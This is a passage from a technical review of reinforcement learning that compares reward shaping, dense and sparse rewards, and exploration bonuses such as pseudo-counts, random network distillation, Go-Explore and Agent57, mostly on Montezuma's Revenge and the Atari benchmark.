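There is, however, a good theoretical reason to remove this reward. It has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but it is set to zero on the last step of an episode, so the robot keeps the reward for the potential it has built up. Suppose the weight is 1, success also earns a reward of 1, and discounting is negligible. A policy that always gets three quarters of the way and then stalls receives 0.75. Another policy finishes the job from the same three-quarter point 40% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. It receives an average of 0.4 · 1.75 = 0.70, so training would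 favour the policy that never succeeds. This distortion disappears if the weight falls to zero. Fading can be harmful, though. It ruined agents with a novelty bonus in Forbes and colleagues' experiments on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Crystals, bins and missing paragraphs

In some tasks dense reward saves time and nothing else. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to line up a crystal with an X-ray beam. The agent sees the pattern of spots that the crystal casts on a detector and turns the crystal by up to 10 degrees about each of two axes, until it is within 5 degrees of the target. At step t, the dense reward is

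100 · (d_{t−1} − d_t) / (d₀√t)

where d is the remaining angle and d₀ the angle at the start. Arriving within 50 steps earns another 100. The sparse alternative is −1 per step and 100 on arrival. Over five training runs on a cubic crystal, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same performance by the end.

The dense reward isn't a difference of potentials, because the same movement earns less at later steps. An agent could therefore gain reward by moving back and forth. But an agent that started 60 degrees away and kept moving over the same 10 degrees would earn only about 10 in total, however long it continued, while reaching the target earns 100, so the flaw is harmless here. The test was also easy for sparse reward, because a cubic crystal has several equivalent target directions and an agent is more likely to find one by chance than with a less symmetrical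 crystal.

In bin packing, where the task is to fit items of given sizes into as few bins as possible, a dense reward did worse than a simpler one. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (Aydın, 2026) starts with every item in its own bin, merges two bins at each step, and earns a reward of 1 per merge. Each merge removes one bin, so 50 items and 24 merges leave 26 bins, and the agent earns the most reward by using the fewest bins. To encourage tight packing, Aydın then added a shaping reward of 2ab for merging two bins filled to fractions a and b of their capacity.

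On a benchmark of 1,615 problems, the agent found 729 optimal packings with the simple reward and 342 with the shaped one. Shaping raised the average excess over the optimal number of bins from 2.31% to 3.81%, which is worse than the 2.66% achieved by a standard rule that places the largest items first. Shaping helped in only one of the nine families of problems, where it cut the excess from 11.88% to 10.47%. In that family, the best packing fills every bin exactly with three items, so the solution requires tight packing.

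The shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for the added term, as in the example by Grześ. The term equals the increase in a potential, the sum of the squared fill levels, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab and there is no discounting. But the potential isn't zero when the episode ends, and it depends on the final packing. Two bins that are 100% and 50% full have a potential of 1.25, while two that are both 75% full have 1.125, so the agent earns more for the first packing even though both use two bins.

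This failure may still not explain the damage. The agent loses 1 in reward for each extra bin, so the shaping can change which packing is best only if it adds more than 1 for the tighter one. On the training problems, which need about 26 bins and fill them to roughly 94% on average, the potential could differ by at most 1.5. Aydın blames a bias towards tight local packings, but trained only one agent per reward and tried only one weight. In the tuning tests, repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.4 bins. The overall deterioration of 1.5 percentage points is 0.3 bins on a problem that needs 20, though some families lost far more. This is good evidence against that trained agent but weaker evidence against the reward.

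The value of partial credit can also depend on the model. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained language models to put them back in order. The dense reward is the share of paragraphs in the right place, if the model uses each one exactly once. The sparse reward is 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise. A random ordering of eight paragraphs puts one in the right place on average, for a dense reward of 1/8, but has only a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect.

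Despite that difference, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored similarly with both rewards on a separate test of long-document skills, while Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with the sparse one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that perfect answers were too rare for stable training. But training began with two missing paragraphs, where a random guess is right half the time, so both models had a chance to learn the task before it became hard. It is unclear why only Qwen2.5-7B needed partial credit.

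### Few good actions or late reward

*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sparse reward. A reward is spatially sparse if few actions earn much of it, and temporally sparse if it arrives only after a long sequence of actions. Partial credit for a travel plan reduces spatial sparsity because more plans earn something, but it doesn't reduce temporal sparsity because the model still receives its reward only at the end.

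They separate the two in a simple mathematical model. The agent makes a series of movements towards a target, and its final position is their sum. It receives reward only at the end, in an amount that falls off like a bell curve with distance from the target. There is also a small cost for effort. Let d be the distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, measured in effective target widths, which include the spread of the agent's own random exploration. When d is large, the learning time grows roughly as

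e^(d²/2) / d²

Learning takes roughly 15 times as long when the agent starts 4 widths away instead of 3, and roughly 50 times as long when it starts 5 away instead of 4. The time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent can move. The formula doesn't include the number of steps per episode. Late reward only adds a final phase in which the agent, already able to hit the target, learns to take a straighter path.

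A curriculum can keep learning time from exploding as the initial distance to the target increases. If the agent explores widely when far from the target and less as it gets closer, learning time grows only with the cube of the initial distance, so starting at 4 widths instead of 3 takes about 2.4 times as long. The time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

This fits the TravelPlanner results fairly well. Imitation moved the models close enough to the target to succeed sometimes, and denser reward made little difference after that. The robot results fit less well, because a better way of assigning credit across subtasks helped much more than denser reward did, which suggests that delayed reward was a serious obstacle.

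The model's assumptions help to explain the conflict. Vastola and Rajan assume small updates and a very large number of episodes, so that chance variation averages out. In practice, much of the difficulty with late reward is that it gives only noisy information about which actions deserved the credit. Their agent also uses separate parameters for each time step and can't react to what happens during an episode. Only the sum of its movements decides whether it hits the target, so one bad movement can be offset by another. A wrong action in the combination lock can't be offset this way, so lengthening that task also makes the reward spatially sparser. Delay therefore need not slow learning exponentially, but it could still slow learning considerably outside this model.

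### Reward functions written by language models

The small gains in most of these comparisons might only reflect ordinary reward design. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) obtained much larger gains by having GPT-4 write the reward functions. GPT-4 received a description of a robot task and the simulated environment's code, and wrote 16 candidate rewards. The system trained a policy with each, measured how well it did the task, and gave the best reward back to GPT-4 with its training statistics. Each run repeated this for five rounds, trying 80 rewards in total. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

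Better specification is a plausible main source of that gain. Density can't be, because the human rewards were dense too. A dense reward is a weighted sum of terms, and changing the terms or weights can make it match the task much more closely. GPT-4's early rewards were on average worse than the human ones and overtook them only after several rounds, so much of the gain came from search. Feedback made the search more efficient, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 candidates written all at once.

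The search also depended on people to define success in advance. *Eureka* ranked its candidate rewards by a task score supplied with each environment, then used the same score to compare the best candidate with the human reward. A human designer might also have wanted smooth or efficient movement, which that score may not measure. Where no such score exists, someone has to judge the results. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) had people compare videos of the trained behaviour and used their preferences to decide which rewards to keep and modify.

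Automatic reward design has been less successful without a search over many candidates. The machine-made potentials of Müller and Kudenko outperformed a hand-written dense reward in only one of five tasks. Their method differs from *Eureka* in several other ways, so this is only weak evidence that search is the important component. A direct test would give human designers the same number of attempts as the language model, letting them write and train with 80 rewards and choose among them using the same task score.

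## Montezuma's Revenge and the rise of exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses, unlike shaping rewards, don't need a designer who can recognise progress. Since 2016, researchers have tested many of them on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player guides an explorer through a pyramid full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and the player scores points for events such as picking up a key or opening a door. These events can be hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play.

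### Seventy decisions to the first key

The first points come from a key in the opening room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves needed to reach it: go down a ladder, jump to a pole and from there to a platform, go down a second ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. Agents usually choose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. At that rate the route takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). Many mistakes along the way cost a life. DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration scored 0 after 200 million frames, the equivalent of 39 days of continuous play.

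The game is much easier than a combination lock of the same length, because many sequences of actions lead to the key. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, reports that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Over DQN's 50 million decisions, random play would have found the key roughly a hundred times, so DQN's score of zero was partly a failure to learn from rare successes. Later algorithms with no exploration bonus reliably averaged about 2,500 points, which is a fairer baseline than zero for judging a bonus. An average human scores 4,753.

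### Counting screens that never repeat

The oldest kind of bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state:

bonus = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 at a count of one, 0.5 at four and 0.1 at a hundred. The square root comes from statistics. The uncertainty in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable. A bonus of β/N shrinks faster, and theorists have proved that it can explore too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

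Counting works in a small maze but not in a video game, where the exact same screen rarely appears twice. If an enemy has moved by a few pixels, the screen is new and its count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has already processed. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of this screen among n̂ screens in total, the two probabilities would be

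ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second gives N̂ + 1 = ρ′(N̂/ρ + 1), and solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose training on the screen once raises its probability from 0.04 to 0.05. Then N̂ = 0.04 · 0.95 / 0.01 = 3.8, as if the screen had appeared 3.8 times in 95 observations. If the probability had risen to 0.10, N̂ would be only 0.6, because a large jump means the model had learned little about such screens before. Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus to 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.026 in the first case and 0.064 in the second. The 0.01 prevents division by zero and limits the bonus to 0.5.

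A pseudo-count also carries over between similar screens. In the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time.

Within 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. People usually quote the score of 6,600 that one run was consistently reaching by 100 million frames, but the average was 3,700 in the comparison by Burda and colleagues. Some of the score also came from a change to the learning algorithm. DQN updates its Q-values using its own estimate of future reward, and Bellemare and colleagues mixed in the return the agent actually collected, which improved results both with and without the bonus. The exploration is easier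 to credit to the bonus, because the agent without it saw far less of the pyramid.

Their density model was simple, so the obvious next step was a better one. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) tested how much exploration would improve with PixelCNN, then one of the best image models. By 2018, according to Burda and colleagues, that method and three others had matched the 2016 result on Montezuma's Revenge, but none had exceeded it. Better novelty measures may still have sped up learning or helped in other games.

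### Rewarding errors in prediction

Another family of bonuses rewards the agent for errors in predicting what will happen next. Predictions improve with practice, so the error is usually high in unfamiliar places. But if the agent had to predict every pixel, it would also earn a bonus for details that have nothing to do with its actions, such as a flickering torch.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to ignore such details. It uses a neural network to turn each screen s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s). The network trains on a guessing task: given the features of two successive screens, it must work out which action the agent took between them. The explorer's position helps with this guess and the torch does not, so training favours features that describe things the agent can affect. A second network receives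 the current features and the chosen action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}). The bonus is proportional to the squared error:

bonus = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where η sets the scale. If the predicted features are (0.2, 0.9) and the actual ones are (0.5, 0.5), the squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The error shrinks as the agent repeats the action in similar places. It stays high if the outcome is truly random, however, and an agent can get stuck collecting that bonus.

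### Copying a random network

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues published in 2018, also pays for prediction errors but doesn't ask the agent to predict the future. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The predictor f̂ trains on the screens the agent visits to reproduce that list. The bonus is the remaining error:

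bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor learns to copy the target's meaningless output on screens like those it has trained on and does worse on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, which avoids the randomness that causes trouble when an agent predicts the next screen.

Burda and colleagues also had their agent estimate the future task reward V_E and the future bonus V_I separately, then add them to get the value of a state, so a lost game can be treated differently in each estimate. The task return ends when the game does. Otherwise the agent could take an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. The bonus return continues into the next game, which makes a risky jump towards an unexplored room worth trying, because losing only delays the agent by the time it takes to get back.

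The two rewards can also have different discount factors. A task reward 500 decisions away keeps 0.7% of its value if γ is 0.99 and 61% if γ is 0.999. Raising γ to 0.999 for the task reward greatly improved scores, but raising it for the bonus lowered them. Letting the bonus continue after a lost game helped the agent find more rooms but barely changed its average score. Estimating the two rewards separately brought no benefit when both ended with the game. Much of the improvement within this design thus came from giving more weight to distant task rewards, with the bonus unchanged.

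### From 2,500 to 14,000 points

The main results up to 2018 were as follows.

| Agent | Frames of training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 0 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts, best run | 100 million | 6,600 |
| PPO without a bonus | 2 billion | 2,497 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 2 billion | 8,152 |
| The same with more parallel games | 16 billion | 10,070 |
| The best of those runs | 16 billion | 14,415 |

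The scores of 2,497 without the bonus and 8,152 with it are the best evidence that it helped, because the algorithm, the discount factor for task reward and the amount of training were the same. The choice of bonus also mattered. When Burda and colleagues instead rewarded errors in predicting the next screen's random features, the agent ended with 400 points and moved back and forth between two rooms.

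Increasing the data from 2 billion to 16 billion frames did much less, raising the average by 1,918 points, or 24%. Some of this gain may have come from other changes, since the agent also played 1,024 games in parallel instead of 128 and made each update from a larger batch. The best run scored 4,345 points above its group's average, a bigger difference than the extra data made, so its often-quoted score of about 14,000 is partly luck. Burda and colleagues attribute large differences between runs to early choices, such as whether the agent first leaves the opening room to the left or the right.

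The scores in the table can't show whether random network distillation measures novelty better than pseudo-counts, because it used at least 20 times as much training data and a different learning algorithm.

Montezuma's Revenge also suits novelty bonuses unusually well. In one experiment, agents that received only the bonus, with no task reward, consistently found more than half of the rooms. In the best setting, four of five runs had a best score of 6,700. The agents scored points as a side effect of looking for novelty, because keys open doors and doors lead to new rooms.

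To finish the first level, the agent also has to save keys. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The agent needs two keys for the last two doors, which block the way to the final room, so it has to walk past two other doors that it could open for an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward. In a smaller experiment that averaged 7,570 points after 1.6 billion frames, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level, but only once.

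### Remembering places and going back

In November 2018, Uber's AI researchers announced a far higher score with a method that used no bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) argue that bonuses have a basic weakness, which they call detachment. An agent standing between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, then wander into the east one and explore all of it. By then it may have forgotten how to get back to where it stopped in the west, and it has already used up the bonus along the path there, so the rest of the west maze stays unexplored.

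Go-Explore avoids this by keeping an archive of places and the best known route to each. It picks a place from the archive, returns there by loading a saved copy of the game, and explores by taking random actions. Neither step uses a neural network. It adds any new places to the archive and replaces the route to a known place if it finds a better one. The program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treats screens that produce the same image as the same place.

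This search produces a list of moves that works only if the game unfolds exactly as before. A second phase therefore trains a policy that can cope with small changes. The agent first practises from a point near the end of a successful route. As it masters each stretch, the starting point moves back towards the beginning of the game.

The trained policies averaged 35,410 points. When places were defined by the explorer's position, room, level and number of keys, the average rose to 469,209, which is the source of the "over 400,000" claim. The thirteenfold increase came from giving the search better information about the game. The test was also fairly easy, because the only randomness was a short wait of random length at the start.

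In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) later tested policies from an improved version of Go-Explore under "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The policies averaged 43,791 points without game-specific information and 1,731,645 with it. The second score is above the human world record of 1.2 million and was limited mainly by a cap on the length of each game.

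Saved games account for much of the speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, loading them let the search finish the first level 45 times faster than replaying the moves would have. An experiment in which a simulated robot arm was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf helps to show how much the archive and the returns matter. Ecoffet and colleagues tested an agent with a count-based bonus that used the same definition of places as Go-Explore. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search needed, the agent had found no reward. Both methods had the same information about the state, so better information can't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't show how a bonus would perform if its agent could also start from saved states.

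### Bonuses that return in every episode

A bonus can also encourage the agent to return to places it already knows. The agent in *Never Give Up*, by Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), keeps a memory of the current episode and empties it when the next one begins. The bonus for a screen is high if even the most similar entries in that memory are very different from it. The agent compares screens using features from a network trained to infer the agent's action, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

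The agent multiplies this episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5. The factor depends on the error from random network distillation, so it reflects novelty over all of training. The agent still receives a bonus the first time it enters a room in a new game, even if it has visited that room in a thousand earlier games, and it can receive five times as much for a room it has never seen. This addresses detachment because the agent is rewarded in each episode for again following the path to an unexplored area.

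A single network learns several policies, each with a different bonus weight β, ranging from zero, where the policy pursues only the task reward, to values that make it explore heavily. The policies learn from shared experience, so a greedy policy can use a route that an exploratory one discovered. Badia and colleagues report that the method doubled the performance of their base agent on the hard-exploration games.

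*Agent57* (2020) keeps this agent's measure of novelty but changes how the agent uses and learns from the bonus in three ways. A controller chooses during training which mixture of novelty and task reward to pursue and how far ahead to look, the network represents its value estimates differently, and the agent learns from longer sequences of play. Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. Both agents trained on tens of billions of frames, and Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57 was tested on easier, mostly deterministic versions of the games.

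More recent bonuses have not raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge by much. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists scores of 9,429 for MEME, Agent57's successor, and about 14,500 for BYOL-Hindsight, a 2023 method designed to better handle random outcomes. Random network distillation averaged 8,152 to 10,070 in 2018. These figures come from separate papers with different amounts of training, so a newer method might have reached a similar score with much less data.

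Training time can change the result. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that a reimplementation of Never Give Up found no reward in 50 million steps, while an agent rewarded for improving its predictions had some success within 20 million steps. This is weak evidence against Never Give Up because the original experiments trained it for far longer.

### Where the game stands in 2026

The best recent result without game-specific knowledge in the state representation comes from Mhammedi and Cohan, who still use random network distillation, but to choose where to search from rather than as a reward. They run many copies of the game at once. Each copy repeats one random action for a short time, with occasional changes, and the program then picks the copy with the highest score, breaking ties by the highest prediction error. Any copy that has lost a life restarts from the chosen copy's position. Because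 points are rare, most copies are tied, so prediction error, which measures novelty, often determines where the search continues.

This search found routes worth an average of 98,249 points, using 400 million frames per run. Policies trained on those routes, in a second phase that needed far more data, averaged 196,312 points with sticky actions, 24 times the score of the 2018 agent that received the same kind of prediction error as a reward. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the new method can load saved games, treats every lost life as a failure and trains each policy on ten separate routes. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty signal from the choice of copies, exploration failed, which is better evidence of the signal's effect than the comparison with the 2018 agent.

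Other researchers still supply the search with information about the game. *TopoExplore* (2026), a variant of Go-Explore, reads the level, room, keys and position from the console's memory.

Without saved games or such information, and with only 200 million frames, the game remains difficult. Lintunen and Machado trained an agent called Wayfarer that discovers reusable skills, such as moving right and climbing down ladders. It learns these skills from rewards for changing features of its surroundings that vary slowly. The policy that chooses between skills and single actions learns only from the task reward. A handful of these skills can take the explorer to the first key, and some that the agent learned in the opening room also worked in rooms it had never entered. On Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer outscored three strong general-purpose agents, but none of the four beat the human reference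 player.

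## The retest of exploration bonuses on 60 Atari games

The agents that set records on Montezuma's Revenge between 2016 and 2018 differed in their bonuses, learning algorithms and amounts of training. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) isolated the effect of the bonus by adding each of the main bonuses to the same learner and training it for the same time, first on Montezuma's Revenge and then on all 60 games in a standard Atari collection.

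### One learner, six ways to explore

The learner was a version of Rainbow with three of Rainbow's several improvements to DQN. It updates its Q-values using the rewards from three steps instead of one. It estimates the distribution of returns for each action, while DQN estimates only the average. Like DQN, it stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, but it uses prioritised replay, which more often picks the steps it predicted badly.

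Taïga and colleagues tested four bonuses: pseudo-counts with the simple density model of 2016, pseudo-counts with PixelCNN, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation. The baseline was epsilon-greedy, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The agents with a bonus also used epsilon-greedy, so the comparison measures what a bonus adds to it. They also tested noisy networks, a method with no bonus that replaces epsilon-greedy with random noise in the weights of the agent's neural network. Training adjusts how much noise each weight gets.

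Every agent trained for 200 million frames with five random seeds, and the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The researchers tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual. They tried eight weights for the older pseudo-count bonus and varied two settings for each of the others. They kept Rainbow's settings fixed and did not tune noisy networks, so any bias from tuning should favour the bonuses, at least on Montezuma's Revenge.

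### Old and new bonuses level on Montezuma's Revenge

These are the average scores after 200 million frames on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard to explore because their rewards are sparse.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-counts (2016) | Pseudo-counts (PixelCNN) | Curiosity module | Random network distillation | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
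| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −1.8 | −15.7 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the oldest bonus added about 4,250 points to the baseline. Random network distillation, the newest, scored 171 points more than the oldest bonus, and PixelCNN, a much better image model, scored 376 fewer. Rewards in this game come in large steps and scores vary widely between runs, so five seeds are too few to rank the three bonuses. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the comparison, also with Rainbow, and again found that the bonuses performed similarly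 and clearly beat Rainbow alone.

Taïga and colleagues suggest that recent gains on the game "may be better attributed to architecture change" than to better exploration. This is a good explanation of why newer bonuses had seemed better than older ones, but it can't explain the rise from 780 to about 5,000 points, because the architecture was the same in both cases. However, noisy networks reached 2,435 points without any measure of novelty, so the gain looks smaller when they are the baseline instead of epsilon-greedy.

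### No visible gain on the other hard games

On the remaining six games, Taïga and colleagues saw no difference between epsilon-greedy and the bonuses, except on Gravitar, where epsilon-greedy did significantly better. Noisy networks also did badly on Gravitar, so the bonuses' effect on the reward may not explain their poor results there.

The ties have different causes. In Freeway, all six methods learned to cross the road about equally well, and no bonus was necessary. Only this tie suggests that better learners have removed the need for bonuses. In Pitfall!, every method averaged less than the zero an agent would score by doing nothing, which suggests that the bonuses were not good enough.

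In Private Eye, the ranking of the methods changed during training. After 50 million frames, the agent with the curiosity module averaged 12,156 points and the epsilon-greedy agent averaged 128. By 200 million frames, both averaged about 26,000. Over the same period, PixelCNN's average rose from 680 to 26,765 at the halfway mark, then fell to 12,211. With swings this large and five runs per method, the final scores are poor evidence that any method is better than another.

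### Gains and losses across 60 games

Across the whole collection, Taïga and colleagues compared the areas under the learning curves, which reflect early progress as well as final scores. The bonuses improved performance on a few games and reduced it on others by roughly as much. They did not help more on hard games than on easy ones, so the mixed results were not simply a trade-off between the two.

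The final scores show a similar pattern. Random network distillation scored higher than epsilon-greedy on 25 games and lower on 34, with one tie. Many of these gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance, but some are large. In Chopper Command, it scored 2,675 and epsilon-greedy scored 12,578. The older pseudo-count bonus scored higher than epsilon-greedy on 18 games and lower on 41, with one tie. It scored 27,028 in Seaquest, compared with 16,045 for epsilon-greedy, but zero in Elevator Action, where epsilon-greedy scored 75,946. Noisy networks beat epsilon-greedy on 44 of the 60 games.

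One possible reason for the bonuses' poor results was that the researchers had tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires an unusual amount of exploration. They therefore retuned two of the bonuses on five other games: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. The best weight for the older pseudo-count bonus fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001. Its improvement over epsilon-greedy on the tuning game Seaquest rose from 120% to 140%, but its results on easy games outside the tuning set did not improve. For random network distillation, the best weight stayed at 0.00005, so the original tuning game did not explain its poor average, at least among the weights they tried. However, both times the researchers looked for one weight to use on every game, so the results don't show how well the bonuses would work with a separate weight for each game.

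Longer training did not make the bonuses effective either. The researchers extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and five mostly easy ones. Scores on the easier games kept rising with every method, but on the hard games they mostly levelled off, and some fell. According to the paper's abstract, no method benefited from the extra data on hard games, but the main text makes an exception for random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers acknowledge that settings chosen for a billion frames would probably have done better than the ones they chose for 200 million.

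### Does a stronger learner make the bonus redundant?

Taïga and colleagues propose that Rainbow's prioritised replay memory may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. Suppose the memory holds a million steps, one of which led to a reward, and the agent learns from batches of 32. The rewarding step turns up about once in 31,000 batches if every step is equally likely to be picked, but about once in 31 if it has 1,000 times the average priority. An agent without priorities would have to return to the reward many times to learn as much from it, and a bonus could encourage it to do so.

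The mechanism works only after the agent has found the reward, because a replay memory can't repeat a step the agent never took. That could be why the bonuses still helped so much on Montezuma's Revenge. The mechanism doesn't help on Pitfall!, where no method learned to score.

A direct test would train four agents that differ only in whether they receive a bonus and whether they use prioritised replay. If the hypothesis is right, the bonus should help much more without prioritised replay. Taïga and colleagues did not run this experiment, but later work with PPO provides some indirect evidence, because PPO learns from fresh experience and keeps no replay memory.

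In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained PPO on 61 Atari games with and without a random network distillation bonus. Averaged over the games, the probability that a run with the bonus beat a run without it was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). Prioritised replay can't explain that result, because PPO has no replay buffer. But Venture was one of the games where the bonus helped PPO, and it had made no difference there with Rainbow, as the hypothesis would predict. This is only weak support, because it is a single game and the two learners differ in many other ways.

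Berseth (2025) offers a rival explanation, that bonuses may find better ways to play that the agent then fails to learn. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* compared the best experience that agents generated during training with the average performance of the policies they learned. The best experience was two to three times better, and adding an exploration bonus widened the gap. Some gap is inevitable, since the best of many attempts will always include some luck, but luck doesn't obviously explain why bonuses would widen it.

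If bonuses are redundant, they will matter less as learners improve, but if learners fail to use what the bonuses help them find, better learners should make the bonuses more valuable. Recording the best episodes as well as the average scores would help distinguish these explanations. If a bonus improves the best episodes and leaves the average unchanged, exploration was not limiting the score.

### What the retest left out

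The obvious objection to the retest is that it removed the bonuses from the systems their inventors had designed for them. Taïga and colleagues left out the pseudo-count agent's use of actual returns and the modified version of PPO that Burda and colleagues had paired with random network distillation. They also kept the discount factor at 0.99, although 0.999 had worked much better for the task reward in the original experiments.

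An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), concedes much of this. It describes the omitted techniques as critical to the original performance of random network distillation, but adds that they might help the other bonuses too. That is a fair reply if the goal is to find the best bonus. The retest is good evidence that the newer formulas are no better than the old one when everything else is equal, but much weaker evidence about what a complete system built around one of them can do.

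### Changing the weight during training

Another objection is that the bonus has a fixed weight. *Position* (2024), a paper about benchmarking, describes an agent in a small four-room maze. With a weight of 5, the agent practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had shrunk enough. In Atari, Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a selection of games and found none that helped consistently. A bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved results in James Bond and worsened them in Yars' Revenge. They also could not predict the right weight from a game's difficulty. James Bond counts as easy to explore, but a high weight did better there than a low one.

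Their remedy trains two policies, one for the task reward alone and one for both rewards, and aims for the second to earn as much task reward as the first. The mixed policy maximises

(1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

where α changes during training. When the mixed policy earns less task reward than the other one, α rises and the bonus counts for less. With α at 1, the bonus has half its original influence relative to the task reward, and with α at 4 it has a fifth. In most games α rose over time, as one would expect if exploration matters most at the start. In Carnival it fell near the end of training, and the score jumped.

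This method had a 0.65 probability of beating PPO without a bonus, compared with 0.49 for the plain bonus and 0.59 for a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. Fading therefore improved on the plain bonus, which it did not do in Forbes and colleagues' experiments on Montezuma's Revenge. These probabilities measure how often one method wins, not by how much.

The new method seems to improve on the plain bonus mainly in games where that bonus had lowered scores. On the games where the plain bonus already beat PPO, it averaged 385 times PPO's score (confidence interval about 86 to 757), and the new method averaged 436 times (109 to 875), so the difference could easily be chance. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with the curiosity module.

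*The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma Revisited* (2024) reports a larger effect on a single game, Montezuma's Revenge. A method that adjusts the balance between exploration and exploitation from state to state raised the score of random network distillation from 1,810 to 6,390 and that of plain PPO from 440 to 6,630. Their similar final scores suggest that random network distillation contributed little once the balancing method was in place.

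### One policy to explore and another to score

Designers can keep the bonus away from the policy that has to perform the task, instead of looking for the right weight for the bonus. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) train one policy on the task reward plus the bonus and use it to gather experience. A second policy learns from that experience using the task reward alone.

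They tested this on two small tasks. In DeepSea, the agent moves down one row of a square grid per step, going left or right, and reaches the goal only if it goes right at every step. In Hallway, it has to walk to a goal and stay there, so it loses reward if it keeps exploring. With bonus weights from 0.01 to 100, ordinary agents often learned much less or nothing, while the decoupled agents worked over a wider range of weights.

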